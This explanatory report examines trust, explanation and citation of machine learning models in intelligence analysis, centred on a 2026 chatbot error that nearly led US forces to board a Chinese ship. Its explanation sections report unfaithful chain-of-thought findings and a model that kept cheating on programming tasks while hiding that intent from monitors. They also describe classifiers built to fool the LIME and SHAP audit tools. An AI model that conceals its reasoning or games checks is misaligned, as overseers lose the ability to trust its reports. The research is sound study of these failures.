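# Trust and tamper resistance in machine learning models that inform national security decisions

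## How intelligence agencies use machine learning models and judge evidence

A machine learning model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Intelligence agencies and armed forces use these models to sort, translate, summarise and interpret the information they collect, and officials act on the results. Those officials need to know why a model gave its answer and which sources support it. They also need some assurance that no adversary has secretly altered the model, the data it draws on or the machines it runs on. Engineers call a system tamper-resistant if it is hard to alter in this way. Good explanations and full citations do not make a model tamper-resistant, because an altered model can still provide both.

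Wrong answers also occur with no adversary involved, and a case from 2026 shows how far one of them can travel.

### The Chinese cargo ship

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on four unnamed sources.

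An analyst at a special operations command had asked a chatbot about intelligence reporting on the ship's cargo manifest. The reporting came from US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii. The chatbot identified the cargo by combining open-source intelligence, which anyone can obtain, with secret signals intelligence, which agencies intercept, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. The identification was false. The analyst did not notice the error and used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

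The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first, because commanders received a report that looked like the others they act on. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a close Romanian translation of CNN's text, describes the standard report as the kind of document that military officials trust.

Fewer sources support the more dramatic details of the incident. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* reports that all four sources described a move to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Only one source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the intelligence report more closely, discovered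 that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the boarding, according to both that article and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying or which tool the analyst used. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* points out that, given the Pentagon's push for AI, the analyst could have used any of several tools. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones. The Pentagon and the Hawaii command did not respond to CNN's questions. Nobody alleged tampering, and the known facts fit an ordinary hallucination, a fluent and specific statement that the evidence does not support. But a commander reading the finished report could not have told whether an error was accidental or planted.

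### What a model is and how it produces an answer

A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Its general form is

y = f(x; w)

where x is the input (a satellite image, say, or an analyst's question), y is the output (a label or an answer), and w stands for the model weights, the numbers that determine which output follows from a given input. A modest image classifier has millions of weights. A large language model can have hundreds of billions.

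Training sets the weights. Developers start with more or less random numbers, run an example through the model, measure how far the output is from the one they wanted, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this with an enormous number of examples. No one writes a rule describing what a missile launcher looks like. Whatever the model uses instead is spread across the weights, and nobody can read it by inspecting them.

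Using a model is a separate stage from training it, and practitioners call this stage inference. During inference, the model produces an output from an input, and its weights stay fixed. Correcting an answer doesn't change the weights unless someone trains the model again. The weights also contain no information about events after training ended.

These chatbots are language models. Their developers first train them to predict the next fragment of text across a vast body of writing, then to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The method works as well as it does because probable text is often true, but probable text reads just as smoothly when it is false. Voutaz (2025), in *Machine Learning for Intelligence*, a report for the Swiss defence procurement office, calls generative AI "peremptory: it always delivers a result". That is a little too strong, since current models sometimes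 decline to answer, but it describes the danger to a hurried analyst well.

A language model's weights contain nothing from an agency's secret files unless the agency trained the model on them. The usual way to give the model this material is retrieval-augmented generation. A search system cuts the agency's documents into passages and indexes them. When an analyst asks a question, the system finds the passages that match it best and adds them to the model's input with the question, and the model uses both to write an answer. This process doesn't change the weights, so the agency can add documents every hour and restrict which files each user's questions can reach.

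Voutaz lists retrieval among the ways to mitigate the risks of large models. Retrieval gives a model passages to work from, which are a better basis for an answer than its memory, but the model can still depart from them, misread one, or connect two unrelated ones. The ship analyst's chatbot drew on government holdings, so it seems likely to have used some form of retrieval, but this is a guess because the tool is unidentified.

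### What the agencies use models for

Image analysis is the most established use. Voutaz lists detecting and locating objects in aerial and satellite images, spotting fake images and, as a separate case, assessing battle damage. Military targeting systems combine satellite imagery, radar, human reporting and other feeds. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, AI now mostly helps identify unknown or moving targets, while planners still select fixed sites in advance from intelligence and imagery.

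Signals intelligence analysts often search for anomalies. Encryption now hides the content of most communications, which leaves them with metadata, the record of who contacted whom and when. They can treat that record as a network and use a model to flag when its pattern changes. Models for translation and transcription probably process more documents, because foreign-language text and audio accumulate faster than linguists can work through them.

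Agencies also use AI for search and summary. The CIA built Osiris, a generative AI platform that condenses large quantities of open-source material and is used across the 18 US intelligence agencies. The Defense Intelligence Agency has put a language model named ChatDIA on a top-secret government network. Both examples come from ExecutiveBiz, a trade site that was promoting an industry summit at the time and reports officials' statements second-hand. According to the site, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that AI "coworkers" inside the agency's analytics platform will help with basic tasks such as drafting and editing but will not do the analysts' thinking for them. That separation is hard to maintain in practice. The ship analyst used AI for formatting, a basic task, but had already used it to work out what the cargo was.

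Fortune (2024) reported that a contractor, Rhombus Power, used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead with 80% certainty. One correct forecast is little evidence that the method is reliable. Forecasts made with 80% certainty should be wrong one time in five, and a reader could check this only with a full list of the company's forecasts, including those that failed.

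Official adoption figures measure how much agencies use AI more than how much they depend on it. Ellis said the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025. According to a Pentagon figure repeated in TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*, more than 1.3 million of the department's personnel had used GenAI.mil, its general-purpose AI platform, within five months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's strategy of January 2026 aimed to give all three million of the department's civilian and military staff access to AI models, so the platform had reached over two fifths of them. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* lists the platform's advertised purposes as research, formatting documents and analysing imagery. The user count includes both officers who used it once to shorten an email and officers who ask it about ship manifests every day. The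 share of finished intelligence reports that contain a model's judgement would be more useful, but the department's user count does not provide it.

US intelligence agencies are under pressure to use AI more. CIA Director John Ratcliffe said in June that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach, and the White House told defence and intelligence agencies to speed up in a memorandum the same month. If CNN's sources are right, checking has not kept pace. According to the summary of their accounts in Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, different parts of the government use different tools and safety standards, and there is no single standard for verifying what the tools produce. Some officials also said that AI has led to pressure on analysts to produce work faster.

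### How analysts rate a source and its information

Intelligence services developed methods for assessing unreliable informants long before they had chatbots. Many Western services and armed forces use a two-part code called the Admiralty or NATO system. A letter rates the source: A for reliable, B for usually reliable, C for fairly reliable, D for not usually reliable, E for unreliable and F for not yet possible to judge. A number rates each piece of information: 1 for confirmed by other sources, 2 for probably true, 3 for possibly true, 4 for doubtful, 5 for improbable and 6 for impossible to judge.

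Analysts rate the source and the information separately so that one rating doesn't influence the other. An informant with a good record can pass on a false rumour, which might be rated B5, and a known liar can report something that three other sources confirm, which would be rated E1. Without separate ratings, analysts tend to decide whether a report is true from its source's reputation, or to trust a source more because they find the report agreeable.

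A second report confirms the first only if its source is independent. Outlets in several countries and languages carried the cargo ship story, for example, but all of them were repeating CNN, so reading ten articles gave a reader no more than the same four anonymous sources. Analysts call this circular reporting. It is an obvious risk with language models, which can draw on five documents that all derive from a single original.

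Sensors such as cameras and antennas have no motives, so analysts ask different questions about them than about human sources. They ask what the sensor could have detected, given its resolution, calibration and blind spots, and whether an opponent deliberately showed it something misleading, such as a decoy.

A chatbot doesn't fit neatly into either category. The letter in the Admiralty code is based on a source's track record, but a model's record on one task, such as summarising news, is weak evidence of how it will perform on another, such as identifying dual-use machinery from a manifest. Its answer is also an interpretation of other people's reports. In the ship case, even careful ratings of the manifest and the intercepts would not have covered the faulty step.

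### Curveball and Directive 203

The current American standards owe much to an intelligence failure that did not involve AI. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative form of joint judgement, which said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. Inspectors found no stockpiles of these weapons after the 2003 invasion. The claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons rested almost entirely on one man, an Iraqi engineer in Germany codenamed "Curveball". German intelligence questioned him and gave the Americans summaries, but refused them direct access to him. He had made up his account, as he publicly admitted in 2011.

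Policymakers received a confident judgement in an official document, with little to show them how narrow its evidence base was. The case resembles the ship report, although a chatbot, unlike Curveball, does not intend to deceive.

Congress responded to the Iraq estimate and to the attacks of 11 September 2001 with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which required reviews of how well analysts do their work. The standards for those reviews followed in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The version now in force is *Analytic Standards* (2015), published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies. It dates from January 2015 and has since been amended. The director approved the standards again in June 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*, the intelligence community's public summary.

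The directive requires analysis to be objective, independent of political consideration, timely and based on all available sources, and to follow nine standards of tradecraft. Several of these standards are directly relevant to machine output. Analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources and methods, including possible deception, distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements, and assess plausible alternatives. A companion, Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, covers how they cite sources. ODNI's list of all such policies, *Intelligence Community Directives*, includes a Directive 505 on artificial intelligence.

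For probability, analysts have to choose from fixed vocabulary:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

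An analyst's confidence in a judgement depends on the amount and quality of the evidence and the analyst's grasp of the subject. It is separate from the likelihood of the event. An analyst might write that a ship is likely to be carrying centrifuge parts, and then, in a separate sentence, that confidence is low because the judgement depends on one ambiguous line in a manifest. The directive forbids putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence because readers confuse the two. It gives percentages for likelihood but does not define "high confidence", so two agencies can mean different things by it.

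If the analyst who wrote the ship report had followed these rules, the report would have described what the manifest and the intercepts contained, presented the nuclear identification as a judgement, named the chatbot as part of the method and considered a more ordinary cargo. The rules may not have formally bound the analyst, because the directive covers the intelligence community's own elements and the analyst worked for a military command. The standards also assume that a person did the reasoning shown in the text, but a language model can produce all of these features on request, including the discussion of alternatives.

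### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is the attitude of expecting a model to be right, and people who trust a model usually check it less as a result. Reliance means acting on the model's output, whatever one thinks of it. A model is trustworthy when it and its surroundings have the properties that justify relying on it. People use the three terms almost interchangeably in everyday speech, which causes trouble because each can be present without the others.

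The familiar failure is trusting a model that isn't trustworthy. Several of CNN's sources said that younger analysts in particular are used to AI tools and inclined to believe them without enough scrutiny. The commanders in the ship case are a subtler example. They trusted the report because of its format, so they relied on a chatbot that, as far as anyone knows, they didn't know had been used.

People can also rely on a model's output without trusting it. Suppose a night duty officer has an intercept in a language nobody on the shift reads, and a machine translation of it that mentions an attack at dawn. The officer may have little confidence in the translation and still move a patrol. That could well be the right decision, because moving a patrol unnecessarily does little harm and ignoring a real warning could get people killed, but the same translation would be a poor reason to open fire.

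A trustworthy model can also go unused. An analyst who once saw an image detector mistake a shadow for a vehicle may ignore it from then on, even if careful tests show that it detects that type of vehicle better than the analyst does. Agencies that respond to a scandal by telling staff to distrust all AI would lose information in the same way.

Raising or lowering trust in general therefore achieves little. An agency should rely on a model only as far as the model is trustworthy, so it has to establish how trustworthy each one is. Voutaz adopts a list of characteristics from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which validity and reliability form the base. Safety, security and resilience, explainability, privacy and fairness rest on that base, and accountability and transparency relate to all of them. He considers these properties very difficult to guarantee at present.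 Accuracy tests cover only part of validity and reliability, and only for the version of the model that the agency tested. If somebody alters the weights afterwards, the test results stay on file and officials go on relying on a model that nobody has examined.

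## What it takes to explain a model's output

An explanation shows why a model gave a particular output, not whether the output is true. In the Chinese ship case, an explanation would have identified the words in the manifest or the intercepts that led the chatbot to its answer, but it would not have shown that nuclear components were on board. People easily confuse the two because a good reason for believing a claim looks just like an account of how the model reached it.

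### Four kinds of explanation

Some models are simple enough to understand by reading them. A points system for choosing which ships to inspect might add three points if a ship switched off its transponder, two if it changed owner in the past year and one if it last called at a sanctioned port, then flag any ship with four or more. Anyone can redo the sum by hand and see why a ship was flagged. This works only for small models, because nobody can follow a rule with ten thousand terms, even if every term is visible.

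For larger models, engineers often calculate a score for how much each part of the input mattered. LIME, a widely used tool, hides different parts of the input many times over, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results:

g(z) = b + a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … + aₙzₙ

Each z is 1 if a part of the input is visible and 0 if LIME has hidden it. Each a is the score of that part, and b is a constant. The formula approximates the model only near that one input. A related tool, SHAP, uses a method from game theory that averages what each part adds to the output across many combinations of the other parts. For images, engineers usually display the scores as a saliency map, a heat map laid over the picture.

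Language models can also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train reasoning models to do this at length. The text is easy to read, but it is also an output of the model, so it needs checking as much as the answer does.

The remaining approach is to study the activity inside the network. Researchers look for patterns that correspond to concepts or steps, then alter those patterns to see whether the output changes. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path in the network estimated the sum while another computed its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the addition, it described the school method of carrying the one, which was not what the network had done. Tracing a model's activity this way is slow, and the researchers said it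 gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### A classifier that relies on the background

Suppose an agency trains a classifier to find mobile missile launchers in satellite images. Most of the launchers in its training images stand on concrete pads, and most of the ordinary lorries are on roads. The classifier does well on test images from the same collection, which have the same pattern. It then labels a new image "launcher" with a probability of 0.92, and an engineer hides parts of the image one at a time. The numbers here are invented:

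| Part hidden | Probability of "launcher" | Change |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.92 | – |
| the vehicle | 0.85 | −0.07 |
| the concrete pad | 0.24 | −0.68 |
| the trees | 0.91 | −0.01 |

The classifier has learned to detect pads rather than launchers. To confirm this, the engineer can paste a lorry onto a pad and a launcher onto a road, and check whether the label depends on the vehicle or the ground. Retraining on launchers and lorries with mixed backgrounds may fix the problem. Until then, an opponent could hide a launcher by parking it on grass, which is why security researchers count some accidental shortcuts as natural trojans.

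A written explanation might well not have revealed the fault. If asked why this image shows a launcher, a language model that can read images would probably mention the tubes and the long wheelbase, because descriptions of launchers usually do.

In *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who developed LIME, deliberately trained a poor classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using pictures in which only the wolves had snow behind them. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier. After LIME highlighted the snow, only 3 did, and the number who said it might be relying on snow rose from 12 to 25. However, the students had studied machine learning, and snow is easy to recognise. A heat map over a radar image may highlight a patch that means nothing to the person looking at it. Users find saliency maps intuitive, according to CREST's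 *AI and System Developers*, but what they infer from a map may not match what the system is doing.

### Who needs which explanation

The Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats (CREST) is a British research centre that the UK security and intelligence agencies partly fund. Its main work on this subject is *Understanding The Problem Of Explanation When Using Artificial Intelligence In Intelligence Analysis* (Baber, McCormick and Apperley, 2021), which reviews existing research and builds a theoretical framework from it. The paper's findings are therefore proposals about how explanation should work, not measurements of analysts' performance.

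The framework's central idea is common ground, which means that the person or system giving an explanation and the person receiving it have to agree on which features of a situation matter and why. The framework has three levels of relevance: a cluster is a group of features that tend to occur together, a belief is a reason why they do, and a policy connects that belief to an action.

*A Human-Centred Process Model for Explainable AI* (Baber, McCormick and Apperly, 2022) describes an exercise in which intelligence analysts examine evidence about boxes that travelled by yacht and van. Some records list the contents as "machine parts", others as "electricals", and one mentions shoeboxes of white powder. Software can find that the boxes belong to a cluster. An analyst may form the belief that all the boxes hold the powder and that the other labels are false, and the policy might then be to order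 forensic tests. Most explanation tools identify only features and clusters, so users have to supply the belief themselves and can mistake a correlation in the data for a cause.

CREST's summary of the study recommends that explanations cover relevant causes and features, suit their audience, let the user take part and, where necessary, help the user act. Baber and colleagues point out that, inside an agency, the analyst, the person managing collection and the manager the analyst briefs are likely to need different explanations. The analyst has to be able to challenge the output, for example by asking what the model would have concluded without a particular intercept. A reviewer needs enough detail to repeat the work, including the exact model version and its inputs, and would want to know about faults like the concrete pads.

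Knowing how much of a judgement depends on a model, how often that model has been right in similar cases and whether anything else supports the conclusion would help a policymaker more than a heat map. The Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS 2024) studied decision-makers in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, a seven-month project for GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which assesses intelligence for the British government. It found that they were readier to trust insights from AI when sources that did not use AI corroborated them. This seems sensible, provided that those sources are independent.

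People affected by a decision need a different kind of explanation. Someone a model has put on a watchlist needs to know which facts counted against them, so that they can correct any that are false. The agency may refuse to disclose those facts because doing so would reveal its sources. A reviewer with a security clearance could receive the explanation instead, but may not know facts the person could have supplied, such as that they were in another country on a relevant date.

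### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation of a model's output is faithful if it describes what produced that output. An unfaithful explanation can still be plausible, and it may even give a sound argument for a correct answer.

Engineers can test input scores by hiding the parts of the input with the highest scores. If the scores are faithful, this should change the output more than hiding parts at random. Adebayo and colleagues ran a stricter test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), replacing a trained model's weights with random numbers. Some popular kinds of saliency map looked almost the same as before. A map that barely changes when all the weights are randomized is very unlikely to reveal that somebody has altered a small part of the model.

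Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer by altering the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If a model gives the same answer after researchers insert an error into its third step, the written steps probably did not determine the answer. Models often gave the same answer despite such errors in the early experiments, according to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024).

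Another test uses a hint. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue that points to one option, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the cue very probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it:

disclosure rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all switched answers

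These tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other and do not examine its internal workings, a limitation that *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* also reports. Failing a test is good evidence that an explanation is unfaithful, but passing is much weaker evidence that it is faithful, because something else that nobody tested may have influenced the model.

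### How often reasoning models mention what influenced them

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., Anthropic, 2025) tested whether reasoning models mention hints that change their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, so a reader of the reasoning would have missed the hint's influence in most cases.

Chua and Evans had published a more encouraging result earlier that year. In their test, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. *Lie to Me* notes that they used only one type of hint, a suggestion from someone the model might want to agree with, on one set of questions. R1 scored 39% in one study and 59% in the other, so the rate depends on the task and the hint as well as the model.

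Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. A model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, answer yes again when the question is reversed, and give a coherent argument each time. The rate of such contradictions was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on. These much lower figures are consistent with the hint experiments because they count contradictions across all the questions, while a disclosure rate covers only answers that a hint is known to have changed.

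Researchers in 2026 have paid more attention to where a model mentions an influence. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how the thinking text of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, diverges from their final answers. *Lie to Me* cites evidence that the thinking text may be the more faithful of the two. Many commercial services show users only a summary of that text or none of it, so an analyst may see the less faithful part. *Lie to Me* also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well a person can follow what a model is doing from its text. A model can appear faithful but still be hard to monitor because it leaves out important factors, and this varies sharply between model families.

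Written reasoning is still useful despite these results. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, but a long calculation is harder to do that way. In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the hint experiments with hints that were hard to use, and the models' reasoning nearly always revealed them. An analyst can therefore learn more from a model's reasoning when it makes a complicated inference than when it makes a quick identification. Developers have since replaced the models in all the 2025 experiments, so an agency would have to measure disclosure rates for the version it uses.

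### Whether explanations improve decisions

Even a faithful explanation is of little use if people make the same mistakes with it as without it. Hood (2023), in *The Devil You Don't Know*, tested this by recruiting 75 imagery analysts from US intelligence, of whom 47 finished, to count four-door cars in four blurry satellite images. One group saw only an AI system's count, while the other saw counts from six algorithms and a table of statistics for judging which one fitted best. The group with the fuller explanation made fewer errors, 3.94 on average against 6.06 (p = 0.03), but did not follow the AI's advice more closely.

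However, the AI system did not exist. Hood generated its counts at random around the correct answer and made up the output of the six algorithms, so the analysts' better performance can't have come from understanding the AI. The table may have made them look harder at the images, but Hood's measure of engagement showed no difference between the groups.

His second experiment recruited 124 current and former business analysts and editors at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to count mistakes in a text. Participants who received the fuller explanation again made fewer errors (p = 0.008), with no change in their actual reliance on the AI. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the monograph prints the same pair of averages for errors and for perceived reliance on the AI, presumably a misprint in one of the two places. Some participants could choose which explanation they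 received, and about two thirds of them chose the shorter one. Of those given the choice, 89% finished the task, compared with 45% of the others.

In both experiments, people who saw the short format believed they relied on the AI more than the other group did, but they did not rely on it more. (The monograph's summary states their belief the wrong way round.) Asking analysts how much they depend on a tool is therefore a poor way to measure their reliance.

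Studies outside the agencies help show when explanations do harm. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023), which reports five studies with 731 participants, found that explanations reduce unwarranted reliance if they make checking the answer easier than doing the task from scratch. Highlighting a sentence in a document does this, but a page of fluent argument about a ship's cargo probably doesn't, because the reader still has to go back to the manifest.

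### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Algorithm aversion is the opposite, the tendency to reject good advice because it came from a machine. Baber and colleagues describe a traffic-control experiment in which participants treated the computer's suggestions as something to confirm, and often failed to notice that it was referring to the wrong slip road. Systems that are right more than about 80% of the time cause particular trouble, because users have to check them closely for rare mistakes, whereas they would ignore a system that was usually wrong.

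CREST's *Why AI Systems Need to Explain Themselves* says a system should be at least 94% confident before a user accepts its recommendation with nothing else to go on. Baber's team calculated this threshold from a model of human decision-making. The threshold is useful only if the system's stated confidence is accurate, and it should surely depend on how much harm a mistake would do.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in national security. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries did an identification task with advice from a human or an AI. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to algorithms, those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could therefore make staff more likely to trust AI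 too much, though the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found that the military group was less susceptible to automation bias and had better calibrated views of AI. According to the paper, this is the first direct experimental evidence from a military population, but some risks come from decisions at the top of military organisations, which an experiment on individuals doesn't capture.

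### Explanations that somebody has manipulated

The explanations discussed so far were wrong by accident, but Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a model's builder can make them wrong on purpose. In one experiment, they used the records behind COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict reoffending, to build a classifier that classified real defendants by race alone. LIME and SHAP work by feeding a model many artificial variations of its input. The classifier could detect these and used a harmless feature to classify them instead. LIME then reported the harmless feature as the main reason for the model's decisions. SHAP was harder to fool, but it often gave a misleading answer too.

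The attack requires control of the model, which a dishonest supplier has and an intruder might gain, but no access to the explanation tools. An auditor could run an unaltered copy of LIME correctly and still certify a biased classifier.

*SHLIME* (2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment with combinations of the two tools, some of which detected the hidden bias better. This helps against the classifier tested, but a builder who knows which combination the auditor uses could design another classifier to evade it.

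Someone who can alter a model's input but not the model itself can also manipulate an explanation. *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame* (Dombrowski et al., 2019) showed that imperceptible changes to an image could make the saliency map show almost any chosen pattern while the model's output stayed nearly the same. Training meant to improve a model's behaviour can also make its written reasoning misleading, even if nobody intends to deceive users. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing down its intention to cheat on programming tasks, it eventually stopped writing the intention down but continued to cheat.

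### Readable models or tested performance

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones after the fact. She reasons that an explanation that matched the original model in every case could replace it, and any other explanation is sometimes wrong. She also disputes that readable models are less accurate. For example, a few short rules about age, sex and previous offences predict rearrest about as well as the COMPAS model does.

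Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, replies with an example from medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had evidence that it was effective. In his view, demanding an explanation can lead to deaths if it means rejecting a more accurate system. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam go further in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). They consider explanations of individual decisions too unreliable to reassure anyone and would put the effort into rigorously validating the models instead.

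Much of the disagreement stems from the kind of data involved. Rudin's case for readable models is strongest when the input is a table of recorded facts, as it is for a watchlist or a ship-inspection score. An agency that uses an opaque model on such data should have to show that the model predicts substantially better than a readable one. Nobody has a short set of rules that can transcribe or translate a phone call, so for those tasks the practical choice is between an opaque model and a human linguist.

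London's comparison is also weaker in intelligence work than in medicine, because an opponent, unlike a disease, may learn what a detector looks for and change its behaviour. Agencies also have few confirmed examples of the rare events that matter most, such as preparations for a surprise attack, so they can't test a model on thousands of them. A performance test covers only the kinds of input that somebody thought to include, so the classifier that detects concrete pads would pass any test in which all the launchers stand on pads.

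## What it takes to cite a model and trace its sources

An analyst who can't tell how a model reached its answer can still check that answer against documents. The analyst must be able to cite the model, so that readers know a machine contributed to the judgement and which one. Readers must also be able to trace the model's claims to sources they can open. A report can meet one of these requirements without the other. For example, it might say that the analyst "used a chatbot" but give no sources for the chatbot's claims, or it might include a page of footnotes without disclosing that a chatbot assembled them.

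### What Directive 206 requires

Directive 206 took effect in January 2015 and sets the sourcing rules for finished American intelligence. ODNI requires a numbered endnote whenever the text names a source, or whenever a judgement, estimate or confidence level depends on one. The endnote gives the source's originator, title, date, page and classification, and an identifier precise enough to retrieve the exact document. Analysts also describe what affects the source's quality, such as its access to the information, its age, and possible bias or deception. ODNI strongly encourages a summary of all the sources that explains which ones matter most and where they conflict.

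Although the directive long predates chatbots, parts of it suit them well. It defines a source as anything that contributes to the basis of an analysis, from a person to a tweet, and a model's answer fits that definition. If a source may change or disappear, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year, and one of ODNI's examples is the transcript of a chat session.

Another rule is that an endnote should refer to the most original source that presents the information in a usable form. This stops analysts from citing summaries of summaries, but it can hide a model's contribution. Suppose an analyst gets a claim from a chatbot, finds the diplomatic cable behind it and cites only the cable. The endnote follows the rule, but readers can't tell from it that a chatbot was involved. That does little harm if the cable states the claim outright, but it matters much more if the chatbot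 picked the cable out of a thousand others or supplied the interpretation.

### The 2024 standard on citing AI

On 2 December 2024, ODNI signed a more detailed standard for citing open-source intelligence and publicly or commercially available information. It replaced a 2017 standard that was not public, according to Federal News Network. Pangea Research writes in a guide for practitioners that the older version did not mention AI, while the new one covers machine learning, computer vision and generative AI.

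Analysts now have to describe an AI tool in enough detail for readers to judge what it contributed and how far to trust it. For a model that identifies objects in images, Pangea Research lists the training data, the accuracy rate and the confidence threshold the analyst applied. A generative model's output depends on its version, the prompt and any standing instructions. In GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*, ODNI adviser Chris Rasmussen said analysts can cite a model's inferences, judgements and scores, and how it arrived at them.

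Babel Street's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, a blog post from an open-source intelligence company, reproduces the standard's sample description of a generative AI source. The sample names a fictional platform, "TalkXYZ", and quotes the analyst's prompt, which asks for a formal report on Beijing with citations from *National Geographic*, but it does not identify the model's version. Asking for citations from a magazine also does not ensure that the model consulted it.

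When a data provider is not the original source, the standard also calls for the citation to include who created the data, where it is hosted and any changes to it. A chatbot is an extreme case, because it can merge and reword many people's material in one sentence. But the standard covers only open and commercial information, so it would not have fully covered the Chinese ship report, which also drew on secret intercepts.

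### Directive 505 on labels and traceability

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (Directive 505, 2025) also applies to secret material. It requires agencies to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. Agencies must keep data traceable from an AI system's inputs to its outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". Where relevant, they must also design and deploy AI so that staff can meet Directives 203 and 206.

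Each of these duties has limits. Agencies can omit the label for operational or security reasons, or to protect sources and methods. The directive does not define substantial influence, so an analyst who used AI only to reformat a report could reasonably conclude that it needed no label. What is practicable depends on the system. An agency can log every passage that a retrieval system gives a model, but nobody can reliably trace a sentence the model writes through its weights to the training documents behind it.

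Directive 505 mostly exempts free public AI tools that agencies have not modified and use on the same terms as everyone else. An analyst who pastes news articles into a free chatbot may therefore not have to label the result under the directive, although the 2024 standard would still call for a citation. These rules may change, since ODNI's archived list of directives has a notice that intelligence community policies are under review.

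### Why a model's answer is hard to cite

A cable reads the same every time someone opens it, but a language model can answer the same question differently on each run. The model gives every possible next fragment of text a score, and software turns the scores into probabilities and usually picks a fragment at random according to them:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Here sᵢ is the score of fragment i, pᵢ is its probability, and T is a setting called temperature. A lower temperature makes the software pick the highest-scoring fragment more often. If the model gives "likely" a probability of 0.7 and "very likely" 0.3 at the decisive point in an answer, two analysts who ask the same question will get different words 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Under Directive 203, "likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%.

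Users can't always control a model's temperature. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 rejects any temperature setting, so the study used the supplier's default.

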